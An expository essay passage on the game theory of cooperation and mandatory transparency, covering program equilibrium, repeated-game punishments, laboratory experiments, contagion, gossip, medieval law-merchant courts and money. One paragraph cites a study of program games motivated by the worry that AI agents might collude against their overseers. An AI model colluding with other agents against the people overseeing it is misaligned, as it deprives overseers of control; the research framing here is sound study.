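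This evidence is indirect. Capraro and Halpern say that nobody has yet measured α or tested whether people believe they are translucent. They also acknowledge that a model by Charness and Rabin, in which people care about total welfare and the worst-off person, explains the same patterns in these games. If people overestimate how much others can see, a transparency rule that showed them the true value of α might make them less honest.

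### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can be transparent in a way that people cannot. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program to play for her, and each program can read the other's code. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) summarises his solution as a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 1. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and she gets at most 0. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium. Players can choose only rules that can be written as programs, which avoids the problem of the endless list, and they are bound by their choice because the program makes the move.

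Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, calls this solution fragile. Two programs that behave identically but differ by one character would defect against each other. Later writers designed a program that cooperates if it can prove, in a proof of limited length, that its opponent will cooperate. This seems circular when the program meets a copy of itself, since each must prove that the other will find a proof. But by Löb's theorem in logic, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement itself. The two copies therefore cooperate if the limit on proof length is high enough.

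*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) examined programs that have only partial information about their opponents. The motivating concern was that AI agents might cooperate with each other against their overseers, but the game is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, with g and ℓ both 0.5. There were eight programs, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects and the one that looks for proofs. Each program received a signal about which of the eight it was facing. The transparency level t measures how much of the uncertainty the signal removed, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. A program cooperated if it assigned enough probability to opponents it would cooperate with if it could identify them.

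When programs required 80% certainty, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 was mutual defection. At t = 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population, in which the more successful programs spread, reached it. When programs required only 50% certainty, the threshold was 0.14 for signals based on how programs behave and 0.07 for signals based on their code. When they required complete certainty, only full transparency was enough.

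These simulations bear on the problem of the missing choreographer because no simulated population settled on mutual defection above the threshold, even though it remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency. The sharpness of the jump deserves less weight, since each program applies an all-or-nothing rule to its signal, which makes sudden changes more likely. The outcome of some pairings also depends on an unsolved question about the length of proofs. Duclaux and colleagues assumed one answer. Under the other, high transparency still produced full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

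### When seeing cooperation invites cheating

Some models in which players can glimpse each other's current move give the opposite result. *Hierarchy Entropy Degeneration Explains the Rat Utopia Population Collapse* (Mantzaris, 2025), a paper mainly about rodent colonies, includes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 3 and mutual defection gives each a payoff of 1. If each player has a chance q of seeing what the other is about to do, the best average payoff falls from 3 to 3−q−q², which is 2.25 at q = 50% and 1 at q = 100%. Two players would average exactly this if both planned to cooperate but each defected on seeing that the other was about to cooperate.

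These results differ because the players see different things. In Capraro and Halpern's game, a player's partner may see her plan to cheat, so visibility makes cheating riskier. In Mantzaris's game, a player who sees that her partner is about to cooperate can exploit him, and her own choice comes too late to change his. A program that reads its opponent's code can work out how the opponent would respond to it, which a player can't do from seeing a single move.

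Mantzaris's formula probably overstates the damage in repeated play, where a player might refrain from cheating for fear of losing her partner's future cooperation. Seeing his choice in advance makes no difference if she is already certain he will cooperate, but it can do harm if she is unsure. On the scale used here, Mantzaris's payoffs correspond to g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5. If her partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect, cheating gains her 0.75 on average, but once she has seen him cooperate it gains her 1. A threat of future losses worth 0.8 would therefore deter her when she is unsure, but not after she has seen him cooperate. With g = 0.5 and ℓ = 1, seeing him cooperate lowers her gain from cheating from 0.75 to 0.5. A glimpse of a partner's choice can therefore help where people cheat mainly from fear of being cheated, and do harm where they cheat mainly from greed.

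### What a record of past deals can supply

Mandatory disclosure of past transactions shows what people did, but not their current move or the rule they follow. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what they do without changing what the other sees, and each settles on a single program, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. A seller's record is the same whether he plans to honour today's deal or break it. So in a single encounter between purely selfish people, both still defect even when each has an accurate record of the other's past.

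Records can help if character is fairly stable. A seller who has honoured a hundred deals may be the kind of person who honours deals, and a public record could then raise s and lower m in the inequality above. Wärneryd's result suggests looking at how the seller treated people who dealt honestly with him. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) likewise finds that this information can sustain cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma, in a model where people observe a few of their partner's past encounters. If character is not stable, a record can restrain a selfish seller only through its effect on his later deals.

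A rule could get closer to program equilibrium by requiring people to publish binding commitments. A buyer can learn how a seller must respond to bad goods by reading a refund policy that a court will enforce, but not by reading a list of his past sales. Duclaux and colleagues count company bylaws and constitutions among the devices that can serve as programs. However, such commitments need an enforcer, unlike computer programs that carry out their own instructions.

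Compulsory disclosure also lacks the programs' ability to respond to what the other side reveals. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a country that could avoid a war by letting its rival's inspectors see how strong its army is. The inspectors would also discover its weak point, which the rival could then attack, so the country keeps them out and the war happens. In their solution, each side reveals its secrets only if the other has committed to revealing its own and keeping to the agreed settlement. A rule requiring everyone to disclose everything would reveal both the army's strength and the weak point, whether or not the rival had committed to anything.

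Ordinary trade has a milder version of this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a program by the philosopher Peter Danielson that cooperates with others like itself but cheats anyone who cooperates unconditionally. If a public record helped honest people find each other, such a player could also use it to find customers who had never retaliated against a cheat.

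## Repeated dealings when everyone sees everything

A seller with no conscience may still honour a deal if cheating would lose him later ones. The strongest theoretical argument for mandatory transparency is that when everyone can see every deal, a cheat can lose all his future partners as well as the one he cheated.

### Cooperation under the threat of retaliation

Suppose two people play the prisoner's dilemma round after round, see each other's moves without error and never know which round will be the last. Both follow a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect for ever. A player who sticks to it gets 1 in every round, which is worth 1+δ+δ²+… = 1/(1−δ) today. A player who cheats gets 1+g once and 0 from then on. So cooperation is an equilibrium if 1/(1−δ) is at least 1+g, which means

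δ ≥ g/(1+g).

The threshold for δ is the same as the threshold for α in Capraro and Halpern's model of translucent players, where α is the chance that a partner notices a change of mind. Both are one third at g = 0.5. In their model, the partner retaliates at once with probability α. Here, the partner is certain to retaliate, but one round later, so the cheater discounts the retaliation by δ.

The discount factor, δ, depends on how patient people are and how likely they are to deal again. Someone who values the next payoff at 95% of today's and sees an 80% chance of another round has a δ of 0.76.

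Unlike Gauthier's constrained maximisers, players here never have to resist a temptation at the moment of acting. After a defection, each player expects the other to defect for ever, so defecting is the best reply. Because the strategy is a best response after every possible history, the equilibrium is subgame perfect.

The threat fails if the players have too little future income to lose. If both players know which round is the last, they will defect in it. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An unusually large deal causes a similar problem. If a trader with g = 0.5 gets one deal ten times the normal size, cheating gains him 5, and the loss of income from ordinary deals deters him only if δ is at least 5/6. Open records can't stop a trader who plans to cheat once on a large scale and retire, because he has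 no future deals to lose.

### Why group size is no obstacle in theory

Now suppose that N traders meet a new partner in every round and can all see the whole history. A trader keeps a clean record as long as he never defects on somebody whose own record is clean. Everyone cooperates with clean traders and defects on the rest. A cheat gets 1+g once, and then every partner he meets defects on him. The condition for cooperation is again δ ≥ g/(1+g), where δ is now the weight on the next deal with anybody. It doesn't depend on N.

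The arrangement also survives some committed defectors, people who defect whatever the incentives. If they make up a share x of the population and everyone can identify them, honest traders defect on them and lose only the chance of a good deal. The threshold for δ rises to g/(g+1−x). At g = 0.5, a population in which one person in five always defects needs a δ of 38%, compared with 33% if nobody does.

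In the public goods game, grim trigger means that everybody contributes until somebody doesn't, and then nobody does. Each contributor gets r−1 per round. Withholding gains a player 1−r/N once and costs her r−1 in every later round, so contributing is an equilibrium if

δ ≥ (N−r)/(r(N−1)).

With a multiplier of 2, this is 1/3 for four people and approaches 1/2 as the group grows. In general the limit is 1/r.

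| Group size | Minimum δ if r = 2 | Minimum δ if r = 1.25 | Minimum δ if each unit returns 0.5 to every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.733 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.444 | 0.778 | 0.111 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.798 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.4995 | 0.7998 | 0.001 |

So the value of the public good matters much more than the number of people. The last column describes goods that everyone can use at once, for which larger groups need less patience. *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) points out that in some standard models of competing firms, the threshold also falls as the number of firms rises.

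Wolitzky gives the general version, which goes back to James Friedman's work in 1971. Players can sustain any outcome they all prefer to some equilibrium of the one-off game by threatening to revert to that equilibrium if anyone deviates. This works if each player's gain from one deviation is at most δ/(1−δ) times what she would then lose per round. If these gains and losses stay within fixed bounds, the required δ doesn't depend on N. Wolitzky sees "no obvious reason" why cooperation should be harder in larger groups when monitoring is perfect.

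Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved the broader folk theorem in 1986. Each player has a minimum payoff that the others cannot push her below. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 0, because she can always defect. Under a mild technical condition, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each of them more than her minimum. Both results assume perfect monitoring, which Wolitzky calls a strong assumption for small groups and an even more extreme one for large groups. A defender of mandatory transparency could reply that the purpose of the rule is to bring society closer to perfect monitoring.

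### What else can be an equilibrium

Under the folk theorem, cooperation is only one of many possible equilibria. Permanent defection by everyone is another, however patient people are, and in that case full visibility only shows them that everyone is defecting.

Repeated dealings can also sustain waste. Suppose two partners with g = 0.5 and δ = 0.9 cooperate, but custom requires each to destroy 0.8 of their payoff of 1 every round. If either breaks the custom, both defect forever. Following it yields 0.2 per round, which has a present value of 2. The best deviation is to cheat and destroy nothing, which yields 1.5 once and 0 afterwards. Each partner would therefore be worse off breaking the custom alone.

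Other equilibria are unfair. In a public goods game with 100 people, a multiplier of 2 and a δ of 0.9, suppose 60 people contribute in every round and the other 40 never do. Each contributor gets 0.2 per round and each free rider gets 1.2. If all the contributors stop as soon as one of them does, a contributor who withholds gets 1.18 once and nothing later, while continuing to contribute is worth 2 in total, after discounting. Each contributor therefore does better to continue, even though everyone can see who the free riders are.

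Boyd and Richerson's *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (1992) reaches a similar conclusion using an evolutionary model, in which more successful behaviour spreads. If punishment is severe enough, strategies that punish both rule-breakers and people who fail to punish them can stabilise any behaviour that is costly to the individual, whether or not it helps the group. Visibility makes breaches of a harmful rule as easy to punish as breaches of a useful one. This gives some theoretical support to the worry in the LessWrong post that a transparent society might harden into a single orthodoxy.

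### Punishments that people would rather call off

Under grim trigger, once one partner cheats, both earn 0 per round for ever, even though each could earn 1 if they cooperated again. Either could propose starting again, and both would gain by agreeing. But if they expect to do this, the threat of punishment doesn't deter cheating. Grim trigger is subgame perfect because neither player can gain by departing from it alone, but that doesn't rule out both gaining by agreeing to depart from it together.

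One solution is a punishment that the victim doesn't want to cancel. Suppose the cheat must cooperate for one round while his victim defects, after which both go back to cooperating. If he refuses, he faces the same punishment in the next round. The victim gets 1+g during the punishment, more than the 1 she would get by forgiving him at once.

This works if two conditions hold. A player who cheats gains g now but loses 1+ℓ in the next round, when he gets −ℓ instead of 1, so deterring him requires δ ≥ g/(1+ℓ). If he refuses the penance, he avoids losing ℓ now but again loses 1+ℓ in the next round, so he will accept it only if δ ≥ ℓ/(1+ℓ). With g = 0.5 and ℓ = 1, the thresholds are 1/4 and 1/2, so the pair needs a δ of at least 1/2, compared with 1/3 under grim trigger.

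This is harder to arrange for a shared pool. If one of four people cheats and must then contribute alone, each of the others gets 0.5 with a multiplier of 2, less than the 1 they would get by letting him off. Under grim trigger in a group of a thousand, 999 innocent people give up all future gains to punish one. They would have strong reason to call off the punishment, and a potential cheat would know it. A large group needs a penalty that falls only on the cheat, such as a fine or exclusion. Transparency can reveal who cheated, but someone still has to impose the penalty.

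Exclusion is more stable among traders who rarely meet the same partner twice. An outcast expects everyone else to defect on him in future whatever he does today, so he has nothing to lose by cheating a new partner. She therefore does best to defect, even if she would like to forgive him and earn 1 from an honest deal.

### How much people must trust each other

A person choosing a strategy for the whole series of rounds doesn't know which strategy her partner has chosen. Suppose it is either grim trigger or permanent defection. With g = 0.5, ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.75, her total payoffs are:

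| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 4 | −1 |
| **Always defect** | 1.5 | 0 |

This is a coordination game, like the one that a moderate penalty produced in the one-off exchange. Grim trigger is the better choice if she thinks the chance that her partner plays it is above 29%. In general the chance must exceed

p* = ℓ / (ℓ + δ/(1−δ) − g).

At δ = 1/3, where cooperation only just becomes an equilibrium, p* is 100%, so any doubt about the other player makes her defect. It falls to 67% at δ = 0.5 and 11% at δ = 0.9. When p* is below 50%, cooperation is called risk dominant, meaning that it is the better choice for someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to use either strategy. This requires δ ≥ (g+ℓ)/(1+g+ℓ), or 0.6 here. The sucker's loss ℓ therefore has a large effect on whether a cautious person would risk cooperating,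 even though it doesn't affect whether cooperation is an equilibrium under grim trigger.

In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from 15 papers to find out when people take the risk of cooperating. The data cover 2,415 laboratory subjects, 32 combinations of δ, g and ℓ, and 157,170 choices. In the repeated games, two people played the prisoner's dilemma and saw each other's moves exactly. After each round, the game continued with probability δ. When it ended, they each started another with a new partner, so they could learn from experience. The table shows how many cooperated in the first round of a game.

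| | 1st game | 7th game | 15th game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation is an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation is risk dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

The last row is a subset of the row above it, and fewer than half of the subjects played at least 15 games, so the final column covers a different mix of experiments. Still, people learned with experience to stop cooperating where cheating was more profitable, while about half kept defecting where cooperation was merely possible. Dal Bó and Fréchette reject economists' common assumption that players will cooperate whenever an equilibrium allows it.

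Trust explains much of the variation in cooperation. In one experiment with δ = 0.875 and g = ℓ = 1/3, cooperation was very high. In another, with δ = 0.75, g = 1 and ℓ = 8, it was very low, although δ was well above the equilibrium threshold of 0.5. By the formula for p*, a player in the first experiment needed to be only 5% sure that her partner would cooperate, while a player in the second needed to be 80% sure. A subject whose previous partner had opened by cooperating was also 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next one. In a society that starts out suspicious, this kind of learning could keep people suspicious.

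Subjects in these experiments often used the punishments that make cooperation worthwhile. In most of the treatments where researchers identified strategies, a majority of subjects used permanent defection, grim trigger or tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. When subjects knew the number of rounds in advance, cooperation tended to collapse near the end, much as the theory predicts.

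### Experiments with larger groups

Even if group size doesn't affect the threshold for δ, it might affect trust, because a person in a larger group has more people to worry about. Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024) separated the two effects in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*. In their main experiment, 252 students at the University of Pittsburgh each played 20 games in groups of two, four or ten, with δ fixed at 0.75. Each player got $20 if everyone cooperated and $11 if everyone defected. A single defector spoiled the round for all the cooperators. Whatever the others did, cooperating cost a player $9 compared with defecting in some groups and $1 in others.

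If a player thinks each of the others will independently choose grim trigger with probability p, the chance that all of them do is p to the power N−1. She therefore needs more trust in each person as N grows. The results below come from the last five games.

| Group size and cost of cooperating | Minimum δ | Trust needed in each other player | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in later rounds |
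|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, $9 | 0.5 | 33% | 50% | 45% |
| 4, $9 | 0.5 | 69% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 4, $1 | 0.1 | 33% | 79% | 41% |
| 10, $1 | 0.1 | 69% | 36% | 18.5% |

Cooperation almost disappeared when groups grew from two players to four at the same cost, although it was an equilibrium in both cases, with the same minimum δ. Cutting the cost to $1 restored cooperation in later rounds to about the level found in pairs, as the trust calculation predicts. The calculation was less accurate for first rounds, where people facing the lower cost were more willing to cooperate than it predicts. The groups of ten did not reach full cooperation in any round of the last five games.

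In another version, groups of four needed only two cooperators, yet they succeeded in 25.5% of rounds, compared with 36% for pairs in which both players had to cooperate. The players in the larger groups had to work out who would cooperate and who would free ride, which is also the problem behind the unfair equilibrium with 60 contributors.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann found a similar decline in games where one defector did less damage. They put people at the University of Düsseldorf into groups of two, three, four, six and nine for 21 games that lasted a minute on average. Players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment. Each player's payoff depended on the share of the others who were cooperating, which kept the minimum δ the same for every group size. Cooperation averaged 57.2% in pairs and fell steadily to 13.2% in groups of nine. Pairs and trios cooperated more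 as they gained experience, but groups of four or more did not, and they rarely managed full cooperation.

The δ in these games was far above the minimum, because a group could retaliate within moments. With g = ℓ = 1, cooperation was risk dominant even for nine players. The trust calculation correctly predicts the direction of the group-size effect, but it overstates how easily a group of nine would cooperate. Perhaps people took longer to react than the calculation assumes, which would have made cheating more profitable.

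Neither experiment made each player's choices fully visible. Boczoń and colleagues told players only whether all the others had cooperated, and Martínez-Martínez and Normann showed them the share who were cooperating. In groups of three or more, nobody could tell who had defected, so any retaliation also hurt members who had cooperated. These results apply best to a shared pool whose total is public but whose individual contributions are not.

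Trade between pairs with individual records is more promising. Suppose that in a large population a share p follows the clean-record rule and everyone else always defects. After one round, the records show who follows the rule. An honest trader risks losing ℓ in that first round and afterwards gets 1 whenever she meets another honest trader. She does better than a cheat if p exceeds p*, the same threshold as for two people, which is 29% when g = 0.5, ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.75, however large the population. Full individual visibility would thus remove the need for extra trust in a large group, but traders would still need as much trust as any two strangers do.

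Talking can supply that trust. Boczoń and colleagues let groups of four chat freely before each game, using the $9 cost that had almost eliminated cooperation. Cooperation rose to at least 95% in first rounds and about 81% in later rounds. But when they lowered δ to 0.5, exactly the minimum, chat produced only 30% cooperation in first rounds and 4.4% afterwards. Chat helped people settle on a cooperative equilibrium when they had good reason to stick to it, but it couldn't replace the incentive. Millions of traders would need something other than a group chat to align their expectations, such as a widely known custom or a law that defines cheating and how others should respond. Publishing everybody's transactions would not by itself create such a custom or law.

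## Cooperation among strangers without compulsory disclosure

When everybody can see every deal, strangers need no more patience to cooperate than two regular partners do. But in theory, strangers can sometimes cooperate even if nobody knows anything about anyone else's past. This counts against the case for compulsory disclosure, which also requires that strangers couldn't cooperate without it.

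### How one defection spreads

In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) described a community that sustains cooperation although its members know only what has happened to them personally. They meet a new random partner in every round and can't recognise anyone. Each member follows a contagion strategy, in which she starts by cooperating and continues as long as she has seen only mutual cooperation. After any defection, her own or a partner's, she defects against everybody for ever.

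Suppose one of 1,000 traders cheats. In the next round he and his victim both defect, probably against two people who have met only honest partners so far. That makes four defectors, then eight, then sixteen. After about ten rounds, most of the population is defecting and the cheat has hardly anyone left to exploit.

As a rough calculation, he earns 1+g per round for T rounds and nothing afterwards, where T is about log₂N, the number of doublings it takes to reach the whole population. An honest trader earns 1 per round for ever. So cheating doesn't pay if

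δ^T ≥ g/(1+g).

With T = 1, this is the familiar condition for two partners, which is one third at g = 0.5. For larger populations it gives these thresholds:

| Population | Rounds before honest partners run out | Minimum δ at g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 1 million | 20 | 0.95 |
| 8 billion | 33 | 0.97 |

The patience required grows slowly with N. In Wolitzky's general version, contagion deters the first defection if (1−δ) log N is close to zero. He adds that no scheme can do much better if information spreads only through pairwise meetings. The thresholds aren't demanding for people who trade often. Someone who trades daily, expects to keep trading and discounts the future by 5% a year has a δ above 0.999 per trade.

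The harder problem is getting the victim to pass the defection on. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, a set of slides on community enforcement, points out that a trader who was cheated in the first round knows that almost everyone else is still honest. If she goes on cooperating, she slows the collapse of cooperation and keeps more honest partners for herself. But if victims behave like this, the threat of spreading defection is not credible. Kandori's solution works when the sucker's loss ℓ is so large that nobody would risk cooperating after seeing a defection, but the ℓ this requires becomes implausibly large as the population grows.

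Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, found a solution for any g and ℓ. After each round everyone sees the same random number, and if it is high enough, they all return to cooperating. Making these amnesties more frequent makes traders more willing to punish, because the collapse they spread will end sooner, but it also makes the first defection more tempting. Ellison set the chance of an amnesty so that an honest trader is exactly indifferent between cooperating and starting a collapse. A trader who has already met a defector then prefers to defect, because others are also spreading the collapse and she loses less by adding to it.

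Very patient players can do without the random number by splitting the rounds into ten separate games, each played every tenth round. A defection in one game then has no effect on the other nine. At δ = 0.99, each game has an effective discount factor of 0.90. Real markets seem unlikely to work this way.

Amnesties also protect cooperation from occasional mistakes, but only if mistakes are rare enough for the population's size. If each of 1,000 people defects by accident once in 10,000 rounds, a new collapse starts about every ten rounds, which is roughly how long the previous one takes to spread.

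Contagion has another weakness in retail trade, where the seller can cheat and the buyer can only decide whether to buy. A buyer who gets shoddy goods still expects the next seller to be honest, so she would lose a good purchase by boycotting. Pei describes a remedy by Deb and González-Díaz, in which buyers ignore cheating during a long opening phase and punish it later, when each victim can assume that many others have been cheated too. This remedy requires a large community and very patient traders.

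### Contagion in the laboratory

Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, tested whether people would use this kind of threat. They recruited 344 students at the University of Pittsburgh for 28 sessions, most with 14 participants. Each player earned 20 cents if both cooperated and 10 cents if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 30 cents and the other player nothing, so g and ℓ were both 1. After every round the game continued with probability 0.9. With these numbers, contagion can support full cooperation in any group of up to 30 people. Everyone also saw the random draw that decided whether the game continued, and could have used it to time an amnesty.

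Players with random partners and no information failed to sustain cooperation. In the first round of the first game, 43% of them cooperated, but the average over all rounds was 7.5%. When players kept the same partner throughout each game, they cooperated more than half the time. Groups of six with random partners did no better than groups of 14. When Duffy and Ochs switched experienced groups from fixed to random partners partway through a session, cooperation collapsed at once. When they switched groups the other way, it recovered quickly.

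Cooperation failed even though many players were willing to join a cooperative majority. In three further sessions, Duffy and Ochs asked each player how many of the other 13 would have to cooperate before she would. Between half and four fifths of the players in each session named a number, and their median answer was eight. Yet cooperation in the games that followed averaged only 4.3%. Random matching gave the willing players no way to form a majority.

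Giving players a little information about their partners did little to increase cooperation. In some sessions each player saw what her new partner had done in the previous round, and in others she saw the average payoff in the partner's last game. Cooperation stayed below 20% in both. This is weak evidence against transparency, because one past action is far less than a full history and doesn't show whether the partner was cheating or punishing a cheat.

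### A few people who always cheat

Kandori and Ellison assumed that everyone is rational and follows the agreed strategy. Ellison warned that a single player who always defected would make contagion strategies fail. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* that if each person has some fixed chance of being a committed defector, average payoffs in a large anonymous population fall to the level of mutual defection. This holds in every equilibrium, not only those that rely on contagion, and however patient people are.

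To see why, suppose that 1,000 traders include 50 committed defectors, and that one rational trader considers defecting for life, as they do. If she does, the population behaves exactly as it would if there were 51 committed defectors and she had stuck to her usual strategy. Nobody knows the true number in advance, and 51 is almost as likely as 50, so traders can't respond very differently to the two cases on average. Her switch therefore has little effect on how others treat her, but it saves her what she would lose by cooperating in every round. Since the same is true of every rational trader, almost all of them must be defecting already.

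Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem includes a formula for how much cooperation can survive. With g = 0.5, ℓ = 1 and a 5% chance that any given person is a committed defector, it gives the following ceilings, on the scale where universal cooperation pays 1:

| Population | Highest possible average payoff, at any δ |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 |
| 1 million | 0.02 |

The theorem depends on uncertainty about the number of committed defectors. If everyone knew there were exactly 50, they would notice a 51st. The ceiling also stays well above zero if the expected number remains at about one person as the population grows. Neither exception seems likely in a real city.

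The result still holds if everybody can see every action in the population, as long as people can't tell whom they are dealing with. It would therefore still apply if a government published every transaction with the names removed. Traders need a way to link past conduct to the person they are dealing with.

A shared pool is hard to sustain even when people are identifiable. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, found that if some people never contribute, voluntary provision of a public good fails in large populations even when the group can reward contributors. Punishing non-contributors can still work. For trade between pairs, an early draft of their 2020 work, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, suggested that communities could divide into smaller groups, though they would give up some gains from trade with outsiders.

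### Partners who recognise each other but rarely meet

If people can recognise past partners, each pair can retaliate privately. A trader who cheats gains g today and loses 1 whenever he meets the same partner again, which happens in any given round with probability 1/(N−1). Private retaliation deters him if

δ / ((1−δ)(N−1)) ≥ g.

This holds in a town of up to about 200 people when g = 0.5 and δ = 0.99. In a town of 1,000, δ must be at least 0.998. Committed defectors do little harm here because each partner learns to avoid them.

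In a city where people trade constantly but seldom with the same partner, third parties would have to punish defectors. *Communication and Community Enforcement* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) showed that without communication this also fails if some people are committed defectors and N is much larger than 1/(1−δ). Average payoffs again fall to the level of mutual defection.

The reason is that behaviour carries too little information. Through contagion, people quickly learn that somebody has defected, but that is always true in a population with committed defectors. To punish the right person, they must learn who defected. In each round, a trader learns only whether her partner cooperated, which is one bit of information, so keeping track of N people takes a number of rounds proportional to N. At a discount factor of δ = 0.99, a penalty 1,000 rounds away has less than a ten-thousandth of the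 weight of an immediate one.

An experiment in Camera and Casari's *Cooperation among Strangers under the Shadow of the Future* (2009) also suggests that names matter. Participants played in groups of four with changing partners, and each game continued with probability 0.95. Even with no information about others, they cooperated more than half the time, far more than in Duffy and Ochs's sessions, which suggests that very small groups with a long future can cooperate without records. Showing participants everyone's past actions raised cooperation only when identities were included. Participants also preferred punishing the person who had cheated them to defecting against the whole group, which contagion requires.

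Names may help even if nobody can check them. Deb (2020), in *Cooperation and Community Responsibility*, proved that sufficiently patient traders in an anonymous market can sustain cooperation if they can announce names before each deal, even though the names could be false.

### Gossip

Talking is the least demanding remedy. In the simplest of Sugaya and Wolitzky's schemes, every trader keeps a blacklist of people she believes have cheated. Before each deal, she and her partner swap lists, and she then cooperates only if her partner isn't on hers. A cheat can't stop the news by keeping quiet, because everyone else passes it on. The news reaches almost the whole population in a number of rounds proportional to log N, about as fast as contagion spreads, but unlike contagion it identifies the cheat. Traders again need only modest patience.

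Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that cooperation of this kind requires messages long enough to carry a verdict on a substantial share of the population. A yes-or-no verdict on each person takes 125 bytes for 1,000 people, less than a text message, and 125 kilobytes for a million. Phones could exchange either list in moments, but people chatting in a market could convey only a small fraction of that information. Large numbers of strangers therefore need some technology for keeping records if they are to cooperate through gossip, but they don't need a law that makes anyone contribute to those records.

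In the simple scheme, the blacklist should include only people who defected on a cooperating partner, so that a trader who defects against a blacklisted cheat isn't listed herself. The scheme can also fail if a trader comes to believe hardly anyone else is honest, since she then has little future trade to protect. Sugaya and Wolitzky constructed a far more complicated version that avoids this. Both versions assume that committed defectors are selfish, not malicious, in what they say. Someone who spread false accusations for fun would be harder to deal with.

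Even honest traders may not report cheats truthfully. Ali and Miller (2021), in *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, found that if both sides of a deal are tempted to cheat, traders have an incentive to report cheats truthfully only when the volume of trade is low. If only one side is tempted, the problem disappears. Markets can therefore gain if one side moves first, for instance by paying in advance, or if an outside authority guarantees one side's performance.

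Fear of revenge can also distort reports. Wolitzky describes a study by Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels of eBay in 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers rated each other. Sellers disproportionately posted their ratings shortly after the buyer posted hers, especially when both were negative. A buyer who expected this had a reason not to complain. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers, which removed the threat.

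### A judge who answers queries

Medieval merchants at the fairs of Champagne often dealt with people they would never see again, from places whose courts couldn't reach them. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990), Milgrom, North and Weingast modelled how a private judge, the law merchant, could have kept them honest without an army or a public register.

Before a deal, each trader can pay the judge a fee Q to find out whether her partner has an unpaid judgment. If the partner cheats her, she can sue at a cost C, and the judge awards her damages J. The judge can't force the cheat to pay, so he can only record that the cheat hasn't paid and tell anyone who asks. Traders refuse to deal honestly with a person who has an unpaid judgment.

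On the scale used here, an honest trader earns 1−Q per round, and the system needs an award J that satisfies three conditions:

- J ≥ g, so that cheating and then paying damages brings no profit.
- J ≥ C, so that a victim finds it worthwhile to sue.
- J ≤ δ(1−Q)/(1−δ), so that a cheat would rather pay than lose all his future trade.

With g = 0.5, Q = 0.1, C = 0.2 and δ = 0.5, any award between 0.5 and 0.9 is enough to sustain cooperation. The minimum δ is 0.36, compared with 0.33 when everyone sees everything, and this minimum doesn't depend on N. Traders pay for queries because the judge hears complaints only from people who queried first, so a partner who knows that a trader hasn't queried can cheat her without penalty.

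A system in which a judge records unpaid judgments is a serious alternative to mandatory transparency. It needs almost no information about honest deals, and a committed defector can cheat only until his first unpaid judgment. But it is partly compulsory, since the judge records a default whether or not the cheat agrees. It also requires evidence good enough for a judgment, traders who can't change their names, and a judge who doesn't take bribes.

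Ellison noted that such institutions may not have been necessary, since contagion could in theory have sustained cooperation among merchants. Duffy and Ochs see their experiment as support for the older view that medieval trade depended on making reputations public. Their students' failure to cooperate shows at least that contagion is hard to use in practice, though students playing for cents had far less at stake than merchants trading for a living.

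### Money in place of records

Money can partly replace a record of past behavior without revealing anybody's history. Suppose that helping a stranger takes 1 unit of utility from the helper and gives the stranger 2. If help is free, everyone prefers to receive it and never give it. If people help only in return for a token, a person who helps today can buy help with that token in the next round. That is worth 2δ to her now, where δ is her discount factor, so helping is rational if δ is at least 0.5. Neither the size of the population nor the identity of the buyer matters. People who never help soon run out of tokens, so committed defectors can't keep receiving help.

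Kocherlakota's *Money Is Memory* (1998) proved that any allocation possible with money is also possible if everyone has access to a full record of past dealings. The converse doesn't hold. A helpful person may run out of money through bad luck, and a thief can spend stolen money. A full record could distinguish the two. Holding money also doesn't prove that a seller delivered good work, and money's value depends on other people's willingness to accept it.

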